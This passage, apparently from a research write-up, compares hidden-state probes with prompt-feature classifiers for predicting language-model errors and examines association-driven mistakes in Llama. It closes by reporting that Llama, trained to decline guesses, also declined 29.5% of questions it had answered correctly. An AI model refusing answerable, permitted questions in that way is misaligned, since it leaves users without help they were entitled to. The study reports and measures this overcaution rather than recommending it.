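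However, the probe had an advantage over popularity, which is a single number. It was trained on 2,000 labelled answers to similar questions, so it may partly have learned which kinds of question are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, including the question's category. Using hidden states changed the accuracy of predicting right answers by −2.5 to +3.0 percentage points, which was within the experiment's noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that hidden states can provide information beyond the output, but that a probe that performs well on its own may not add much.

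Errors from association are harder for every signal in the table to detect. They made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, where a count would also suggest plenty of relevant training data. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had guessed. It then declined 82% of new questions on which it would have guessed, but only 28% of those where an association misled it. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.
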